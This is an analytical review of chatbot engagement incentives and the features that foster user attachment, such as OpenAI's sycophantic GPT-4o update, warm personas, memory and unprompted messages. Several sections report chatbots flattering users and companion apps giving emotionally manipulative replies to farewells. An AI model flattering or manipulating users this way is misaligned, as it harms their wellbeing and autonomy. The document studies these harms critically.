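OpenAI then failed to catch the fault before launch. Small A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

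Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe those signals in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

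In the worked example, the company had to accept slightly worse ratings to gain retention. HH apparently did better on both, so even a company that ignored retention (λ = 0) would have chosen it. That would still have been a mistake, because the users' ratings were a poor guide to what was good for them.

The rollback was only a partial remedy, because OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among those he called too sycophantic. That version had gains in maths, science and coding that OpenAI wanted to keep.

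OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. The second promise directly addresses what went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should be better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as long as OpenAI doesn't measure satisfaction by whether people return.

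OpenAI kept using signals from users. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A person who worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that such signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump". In other passages of the article, which ziyunli quotes on a blog, people involved in the training describe using users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on the company's tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

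According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thinks OpenAI has dealt with the worst effects of this approach. The October 2025 retraining on emotional reliance gives that view some support. Developers could also use the same data more carefully, for instance by ignoring a thumbs-up when the user is in distress.

### The break reminder that OpenAI set aside

The idea for ChatGPT's break reminder came before the sycophancy episode, from a study of emotional wellbeing that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the suggestion only months later, after reports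 of severe effects on some users.

A former Instagram employee said managers there refused to turn a reminder on by default because of its effect on engagement metrics. No such evidence exists about OpenAI. Doubts about a study are a normal reason to wait, and a reminder may have little effect.

Still, OpenAI seems to have asked for different amounts of evidence for HH and for a break reminder. It launched HH based on a small live test, despite its own experts' doubts. It could just as easily have tested a break reminder on a small group of users to find out whether it worked.

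The pressure to grow returned soon after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That target gives a team little reason to welcome a change that would help an attached user come back less often, although the company could meet it with new customers who ask only one question a day.

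Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about this in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

### Chatbots that write first

A company can also raise retention by having its chatbot start the next conversation. In July 2025, *Business Insider* described leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a firm that labels data for Meta, about Meta's unprompted chatbot messages. The project, known internally as "Project Omni", aimed to provide value for users and "improve re-engagement and user retention" (Stuff, 2025). Meta confirmed that it was working on the feature.

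Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* says the messages would follow up on earlier conversations with characters built in Meta's AI Studio. According to The Decoder, a chatbot could write only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could follow up only once.

One message is modest by marketing standards. But the five-message rule excludes people who barely tried the chatbot and includes people who used it a lot last week and have since stopped writing. Some of them will have been busy, but others may be trying to cut down, and they would get the message from a character they had confided in.

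xAI reportedly aimed to increase the time people spent using its Grok chatbot. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* describes Musk championing a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. According to The Independent, the story draws on at least seven anonymous former employees, people familiar with Musk's thinking and leaked documents.

### Do subscriptions align the company with the user?

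Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the Chai study as evidence that companies have strong incentives to increase engagement. OpenAI argues that flat fees align its interests with the user's. Computing costs give this argument some support, because a subscriber who chats for hours costs the company more than one who asks a single question, but pays the same fee.

Computing costs can limit engagement. When Irvine and colleagues had the Chai chatbot draft eight candidate replies to each message instead of four, conversations became about 7% longer, but the computing cost doubled. They stayed with four, partly because of the cost and partly because users dislike waiting.

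The cost may be too low to matter much, though. Willison (2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. That suggests that income comfortably covered the cost of running the models on average, though the heaviest users could still lose the company money.

A flat fee also gives the company a reason to prevent cancellations, which can outweigh the cost of long conversations. Suppose two subscribers each pay $20 a month. Anna uses the chatbot for work, costs $2 a month to serve, and has a 20% chance of cancelling each month. Ben talks to it every night, costs $12 a month, and has a 5% chance of cancelling because he can't imagine being without it. On average, Anna will stay for five months and bring in $90 after costs, while Ben will stay for 20 months and bring in $160.

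Anna would be worth more to the company if the numbers were different. The company can also keep her honestly by making the chatbot better at her work. But the subscription itself gives the company no incentive to prefer her reason for staying over Ben's. The share of subscribers who cancel remained a challenge for OpenAI in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

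Most users don't subscribe. Virginia Business reported in December 2025 that most ChatGPT users had the free version. According to Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX*, Grok had 117 million users, and about 1.9 million of them, or roughly 1.6%, paid for its premium tiers. A long conversation with a non-paying user costs the company money unless it leads to a subscription or comes with adverts.

Business Today (2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had begun testing adverts in ChatGPT, while Anthropic had publicly committed to keeping Claude free of them. OpenAI had earlier considered using ChatGPT's memory of personal details to target adverts, according to The Decoder. If it did, users who confided more would become more valuable to advertisers. Anthropic's commitment removes that incentive, but the company still needs subscribers to renew.

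Platformer argues more broadly that OpenAI will try to reduce emotional dependence among some distressed users while increasing everyone's dependence on its products for work, entertainment and browsing. Relying on a chatbot to fix spreadsheets is mostly harmless, much like relying on email. But one person may use the same account to ask about a spreadsheet in the morning and about their loneliness at night, and a count of daily users includes them once without distinguishing the two uses.

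## Chatbot features that build attachment

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may like its personality, its praise or its availability at two in the morning. Usage figures can't show which reason applies. To find out, researchers have to change one feature while keeping the rest of the chatbot the same, which they have done for only some of the features below.

The studies have also measured different things. Sadness when a conversation ends is a fairly direct sign of attachment. Staying a minute longer or planning to come back is a weaker sign, because people also return to websites they find useful, such as recipe sites.

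### A persona that seeks a relationship

A name, a sense of humour and moods make a chatbot seem like a person the user can grow fond of. If the chatbot also writes that it missed the user, the fondness can seem mutual.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team had found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that goes with seeking a relationship, and could make the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting fixed amounts of it. They randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, described feelings, claimed experiences it couldn't have had and showed a personal interest in the user.

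| Participants' rating, out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness of the chatbot | +0.2 (within the range of chance) |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew fastest with the warm versions. Some people came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Kirk and colleagues treat it as a signal of dependency, though it is only a four-week trend in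 a person's ratings and far from a diagnosis.

On a warmth scale from 0 (the unaltered test model) to 1 (the warmest version), attachment peaked at 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, already about halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

The table's comparison leaves out the unaltered model, so part of each gap may come from the cold versions being unpleasant. The warm versions also changed jokes, claims to have feelings and personal interest all at once. A chatbot that jokes but never claims to feel anything might have had a smaller effect, or the same one.

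De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a chatbot's claims to have feelings appeal to two motives. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they also feel drawn to look after anyone who seems to need them. If a companion acts hurt when the user tries to go, leaving means both giving up comfort and neglecting someone. The theory is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

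A persona also has honest uses. People in Kirk's experiment felt slightly better after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, although this advantage faded. Fiction also needs characters with feelings, and a character who keeps explaining that he is a language model spoils the story.

### Memory across conversations

If a chatbot asks on Thursday about the job interview the user mentioned on Monday, it can seem to have been thinking about them. Over months, such exchanges add up to a shared history that the user would lose by switching products.

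Giving a chatbot memory can be technically simple. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. Before each session, one model read the entire chat history and wrote a profile of the user, a few relevant memories and some goals for the conversation. A second model used these notes to reply to each message. Participants were asked to chat for only 40 minutes in total, but they averaged 3.4 hours. Day also posed as a human friend, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that memory caused the extra time.

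Kirk's team did isolate the effect of memory, by randomly deciding whose chatbot could use their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without it. Yet memory had almost no effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how attached they became, and it moved their ratings only about three points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. People whose chatbot had no memory still thought the warm versions were more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth may partly substitute for memory.

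This is good evidence that a month of remembered small talk does little by itself. Memory could matter more after two years, or to someone who confides a lot. Memory may also fail for the people who use a companion most. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that the participants who talked most lost the largest share of the notes the system had written about them.

Memory is also one of a chatbot's most useful features, and some of its uses have nothing to do with attachment. For example, a user with a nut allergy doesn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe.

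### Constant availability

De Freitas argues that AI companions are unusually strong objects of attachment because they are always available, validate users and don't judge them. A chatbot will discuss the same breakup repeatedly, even when a friend might be asleep, busy or tired of hearing about it.

None of the experiments here isolates the effect of being able to talk to a chatbot at any hour. Kirk's team compared people who had talked to the chatbot for a month with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and took a final survey a month later. The odds that someone chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end were about twice as high in the group that had used it for a month. But the team recruited the two groups for separate studies rather than assigning people at random, and the comparison is about repeated use rather than availability.

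A company could run the missing experiment quite easily. It could recruit volunteers who agree that their chatbot might close at 11 p.m., turn on the closing time for a random half of them, and compare the two groups' attachment after a month. OpenAI's Quiet Hours feature can already close a chatbot at a set time.

Until someone tries this, the case rests on argument and on what users report. The benefit is easier to see, since a frightened person with nobody to call at two in the morning may be much better off with a chatbot than with nothing.

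### Agreement and praise

People like hearing that they were right, and they may come back to whoever tells them so. Training can select for chatbots that do this, as the previous section described. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common this sycophancy is and how it affects users.

Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The chatbots also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

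The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those who received the endorsement were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly, although it had left them more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

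The word "dependence" in the paper's title is too strong for this result. Participants stated an intention after one conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether they came back. The comparison chatbot disapproved of participants, and there was no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the 13% may therefore come from people avoiding the disapproving chatbot.

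One of the experiments varied tone separately from agreement. Its 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a warm, human-like reply or a machine-like one. Whether the reply agreed with them affected their willingness to return, but its tone made no significant difference. Kirk's results seem to conflict with this, perhaps because warmth may take repeated conversations to have an effect, whereas flattery can work in the first one. A single conversation with a warm model also had no effect on Kirk's participants when the team asked them a month later about future AI companionship. Making a chatbot sound more robotic while leaving it just as agreeable would probably not solve the problem.

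Agreement is sometimes correct. For example, someone who has just left a violent partner may badly need to hear that leaving was the right decision.

### Voice

There is weak evidence that people become less attached to a chatbot when it has a voice, even though a voice can sound pleased, tired or concerned. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial from the wellbeing study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The trial compared text conversations with ChatGPT to conversations using a neutral or an engaging voice. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used a voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. The differences were tiny, at 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5.

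*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial, adds that people who began with high emotional dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. People who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who used text.

These results depend on comparing voice and text users who spent equal time with the chatbot. If voice leads some people to talk for longer and others to give up, the two groups may contain different kinds of people, and the randomisation no longer guarantees a fair test. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so some may just have been getting used to it. The trial gives no good reason to single out voice as a cause of dependence, and removing it would make chatbots harder to use for people who can't easily see a screen or type.

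### Messages the chatbot sends first

An unprompted message can make a user feel missed. It also brings back someone who had stopped thinking about the chatbot, which was an aim of the Meta project described in the previous section.

The audit in *Where the Evidence Lives* logged 428 unprompted messages from a companion. Users answered 96 of them (22.4%) within an hour, compared with 72.6% of the companion's ordinary replies. This comparison is biased toward ordinary replies, because a person who has just written already has the phone in hand. The 22.4% may also overstate the effect of unprompted messages, since some users might have opened the app in that hour anyway. A better test would send the messages to a random half of users and compare how often the two halves came back over the following weeks.

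The system was much more restrained than these figures suggest. It generated 56,289 candidate thoughts for unprompted messages but let only 441 through, mostly because a rule blocked themes from its last few turns. Another company could loosen such a rule without users ever knowing it existed.

A chatbot can also take the initiative within a conversation. Yun's team instructed Day to get "bored" and change the subject in some sessions, and to keep asking about the same subject in others. Some participants felt pushed by the persistent questions, and one said the chatbot had "a mind of its own". That impression could make a companion seem more like a person, even though the behavior came from a prompt.

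A chatbot has to message first when a user has asked it for a reminder to take their tablets. The user's request makes that message appropriate, and a company could require such a request before its chatbot messages anyone first.

### Replies that discourage leaving

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of records, and more often in long conversations.

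The researchers had a language model play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then announced that it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and coded all 1,200 replies to the goodbye by hand. Overall, 31.2% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. On the other five apps, the share averaged 37.4% and ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The coding can't show that any company wrote these replies on purpose, since training for engagement could also produce them.

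The team then tested the replies on 1,161 adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The chatbot's answer to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
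| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is large because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply extended the conversation by 82 seconds.

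The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and anger led people to write more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75.4% the person repeated that they were leaving. An engagement metric would count each of these attempts to leave as another message. Many people were being polite. One offered to talk again after eight that evening, although the chatbot had just described holding them by the arm.

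A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so it evidently works without a bond with the user. These experiments are therefore strong evidence that such replies delay leaving, but weak evidence that they create attachment. Guilt did not measurably contribute, as De Freitas and colleagues expected for a conversation with a stranger. De Freitas's later theory about caregiving concerns longer relationships, in which nobody has run an equivalent test.

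In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after the plea. After the hint it was 43, no higher than after the neutral goodbye. The hint, the most effective tactic, was therefore the one least likely to make people say they would quit the app, so market pressure alone probably wouldn't make companies drop it.

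A chatbot sometimes has good reason to say something as a user is leaving. For example, it should probably mention an unsaved document, or check on someone who spoke of self-harm ten minutes earlier.

### How the features combine in teenagers' accounts

Experiments isolate features that users encounter together. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied the combination through 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. The title refers to responsiveness to what the user just said, memory that connects the reply to earlier conversations, and a persona that makes both seem to come from the same individual.

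The posts show how one feature can strengthen another. One user felt guilty about pursuing somebody at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. A persona that acted hurt probably wouldn't have had this effect on the first day. Another user kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and so maintained their shared past alone. This may help explain why Kirk's experiment found so little effect of memory. Users may hardly notice memory until a companion they already care about forgets them, and then miss it badly.

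The same combination helped some people. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else, and another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Role-play also let people describe panic or painful memories indirectly.

An earlier study from the same research group looked more closely at one app, Character.AI. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts about the app by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 43 posts (13.5%), the writer described feeling attached to a character. Some had created one to stand in for a missing or unkind parent. Writers sometimes used the app less when their lives improved, and 18 posts mentioned new friends, partners or other company as a reason.

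The 13.5% can't be used to estimate the share of teenagers who become attached, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", which picks out people who already think they have a problem. The larger study also searched for signs of attachment and overuse, and used a language model to infer the writers' ages. Teenagers who use chatbots casually have little reason to post about it. The posts are useful for learning how attachment can develop, but they can't show how often it does or prove that a particular feature caused it.

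### When a model disappears

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Users who had become attached to the older model's personality protested, and one compared the update to an unwanted breakup. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Days before the update, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise emotional dependency.

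Other companies' users have reacted similarly. When Replika removed erotic role-play, people reported something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. On Character.AI, one teenager wrote of being unable to sleep before an update for fear that a character they loved would be gone by morning. Users in the larger Reddit study missed small things, such as a character's emojis and excited punctuation. Some copied their old chats to a new account or rebuilt the character on another service, but one said it wouldn't be the same companion.

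These reactions suggest that people become attached to a particular personality, and that a better model doesn't replace it. This attachment also gives a company some power over its users. One person kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

But removing a feature can also help people stop using an app. In the smaller study, 22 of the 318 posts complained about updates, while 17 said that new filters had made the app dull and that the writer had used it less or quit. A company that removes a feature to reduce attachment may well hurt the most attached users while making it easier for others to leave. Warning people in advance and letting them keep their conversations would presumably reduce the harm.

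### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The table ranks the features by the quality of the evidence, not by the size of the effect. Memory ranks high because a good experiment tested it, although it found very little effect.

| Feature | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking persona | Randomised, over four weeks | More sadness at parting, more reliance and a stronger wish for AI companionship |
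| Memory | Randomised, over four weeks | Almost no effect on attachment; the chatbot seemed slightly more like a friend |
| Replies that discourage leaving | Randomised, in single conversations | People stayed longer after saying goodbye; no measure of lasting attachment |
| Agreement and praise | Randomised, in single conversations | People were more willing to return; no measure of lasting attachment |
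| Voice | Randomised, but adjusted for time spent | Slightly less emotional dependence than with text; more problematic use with long use of a neutral voice |
| Messages the chatbot sends first | Observational | Users answered 22.4% within an hour; no comparison with users who received none |
| Claims of feeling, apart from the rest of the persona | Argued only, with examples from forum posts | Some users reported guilt about leaving or about seeing other people |
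| Constant availability | Argued only, with examples from forum posts | Some users valued it highly and reported distress during outages |

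## What heavy chatbot use does to people, and whether reminders help

Someone can feel sad when a conversation with a chatbot ends and still sleep well and see their friends. To find out whether heavy use hurts people, researchers have to track how their lives change, ideally comparing them with similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all.

In their 2025 wellbeing study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial of text and voice and analysed conversations that people were already having with ChatGPT.

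### What the trial could test

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes a study for which the team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 at the end. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use.

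The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of the two voices, and to one of three types of conversation. Some participants received personal prompts (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), some received practical ones (such as making a budget), and some could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

Neither assignment made a clear difference. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reported some small advantages for voice, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions, so the earlier voice results deserve little weight.

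Everyone in the month-long trial used ChatGPT. By the end, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, and they also socialised less. Without a comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, we can't tell from the trial whether ChatGPT caused either change, so the results aren't evidence that chatbots are harmless. More than six in ten recruits also didn't finish the study, and people who found the chatbot dull or upsetting may have been the most likely to drop out.

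### Why heavy users were lonelier

Participants could use ChatGPT for as long as they liked beyond the required five minutes a day. Most stayed close to the minimum of 140 minutes over the month, but a few talked for far longer. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less. The heaviest users also became more dependent on it and reported more problematic use.

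Long conversations might have crowded out friends. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness might equally have led to the long conversations. They partly dealt with this by adjusting for how people felt at the start. That helps with participants who were already lonely when they joined, but not with anything that happened during the month. If a woman's relationship ended in the second week, she would probably talk to ChatGPT more in the evenings and be lonelier by the fourth week, even if the chatbot had made the breakup slightly easier to bear.

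The trial took its starting scores for dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it missed any change before then.

Design may affect how long some people talk. Among the heaviest-using tenth of participants, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set subject. But that group was only about 98 people spread over nine combinations, so the pattern could easily be chance. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people talk, for instance by capping half the participants at ten minutes a day.

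### A small group in the usage records

For the second part of the study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them. The classifiers looked for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. The team focused on about 6,000 people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day.

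Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a typical sign. A few showed the signs in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users showed about as many signs as before or fewer, while a small number showed more.

The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey of heavy and ordinary voice users. Only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The replies may not be typical, because people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared on the website, although the voice mode had begun on phones. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increase in the small group.

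### Trials with a comparison group

Unlike the OpenAI study, a larger trial in France had a comparison group that carried on as normal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the trial, which was reported in a working paper from the economic research network CESifo. Half of the trial's 12,365 adults had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed compared with the other half. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

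This is much better evidence of harm than the link between time and loneliness in the OpenAI trial. It is consistent with the fall in average loneliness in that trial, because people who avoided ChatGPT that month might have become even less lonely. But Osmonbekov's article gives no effect sizes, and a trial with more than 12,000 people can detect changes too small to notice in daily life. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, guessed that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

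The French participants also talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, and people who seek one out could respond differently. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments with short conversations about an emotional experience. The result in its title suggests that choice matters a good deal, but AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it.

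Other trials had less worrying results. In one that Osmonbekov describes, first-year students who texted every day with a chatbot built as an "ideal friend" became neither more nor less lonely, whereas students paired with a random fellow student became less lonely. In a New York pilot programme, nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. The article mentions no comparison group, and people who join such a programme when they are especially lonely may become less lonely anyway.

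The two results could both be right, because a student who texts a chatbot may be giving up an evening with classmates, while a housebound 80-year-old might otherwise have spent the evening alone. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said chatbot company can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing."

### How many people show signs of trouble

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis, alongside its figure for attachment. The last column converts each share into a number of people, assuming a billion weekly users.

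| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per million users | Per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 700,000 |

The rows can't be added up because some people show more than one sign. The shares may also have changed in the past year, partly because OpenAI has replaced its models.

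Detecting something this rare is hard because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users really are too attached to ChatGPT, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. It will correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than four in ten flagged users will be false alarms. The estimated share of users who are too attached will be 0.23% instead of 0.15%. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

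The detector can also miss people who are affected, because it depends on what they write. It will probably miss someone who discusses films with ChatGPT every night and never mentions having stopped seeing friends. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people are affected every week.

The figures show how many people in crisis a bad answer could reach, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused those crises. A service with hundreds of millions of users will always have many who are in crisis for other reasons.

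### The dispute over "addiction"

Some researchers study heavy chatbot use with criteria borrowed from substance addiction, such as withdrawal and loss of control. Some evidence supports this approach. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users. Those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from online groups for companion users, so the survey can't show how common such symptoms are. Much of the other literature consists of warnings. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counts nine articles that raise the risk of emotional dependence and further isolation.

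Critics object that criteria designed for drug addiction can classify ordinary behaviour as a disorder. For example, someone whose best friend moves abroad may also feel upset, think about the friend constantly and check their phone too often. The milder term "problematic use" doesn't imply a disease, but someone still has to decide which use is a problem.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general-purpose chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI, but on average those 74 disagreed with the statements that researchers use to measure dependence. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was to disagree strongly, the same as for the other respondents.

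Their written answers explain why. By dependence, they mostly meant turning to a chatbot first for everything, handing over schoolwork and decisions, and feeling their own abilities fade. One programmer had noticed their coding skills weaken as they reviewed more code and wrote less. Another participant felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship.

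So a questionnaire about craving and distress could miss most of these people, while the survey question "are you dependent?" would group them with people who can't bear to be without a companion. A student who can no longer start an essay alone and a teenager grieving for a deleted character probably need different help.

The word "addiction" also affects who gets blamed. It can suggest a disorder in a few vulnerable users, which is how the Reno model's developers talk about gambling, or an addictive product, as in the lawsuits against Meta. A questionnaire score doesn't establish either. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the two groups differed clearly on one of 15 design features, the way a chatbot validated their thoughts and feelings. Those who felt dependent said this had somewhat increased their use, which suggests that both the user and the product play a part.

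### Overreliance as a pattern of conversation

One way around the dispute is to judge the kind of reliance rather than the amount of use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats emotional reliance on a chatbot as acceptable in itself and examines what people write for signs that it has become compulsive, exclusive or a threat to their autonomy.

On this definition, a man who talks to a companion for two hours every evening and still sees his friends isn't necessarily overreliant, but a woman who spends ten minutes a day asking one whether her boyfriend has treated her badly, and believes its answer over her own judgement, might be.

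The taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance. A separate list has 35 harms, such as distress caused by the chatbot or damage to another relationship. Keeping the lists apart lets researchers check whether the behaviours and the harms occur together.

The team looked for the 14 behaviours and for harms in 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but only 10.5% (12 histories) contained a harm. Both were very unevenly spread. Five histories accounted for more than 60% of the user messages that showed one of the behaviours.

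The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because the two most common behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, are close to the normal use of a companion app. Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence. The behaviours closest to their definition of dependence were rare. Five histories contained claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, and one showed the user compulsively returning to the chatbot.

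Compulsion may have been rare partly because many of the histories were too short to show a habit of coming back. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

Behaviour and harm also coincide partly by definition. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so a user who depends on the chatbot for comfort can count on both lists. Other harms are more distinct, such as the guilt one woman told her companion she felt for not making more time for it.

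Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the team's standard. They failed completely on compulsive return and on feeling no need to talk to anyone else, both of which had very few examples. One message in five in the tests showed the behaviour in question. The share would be much lower in real conversations, so more of the flagged messages would be false alarms, as with OpenAI's estimates.

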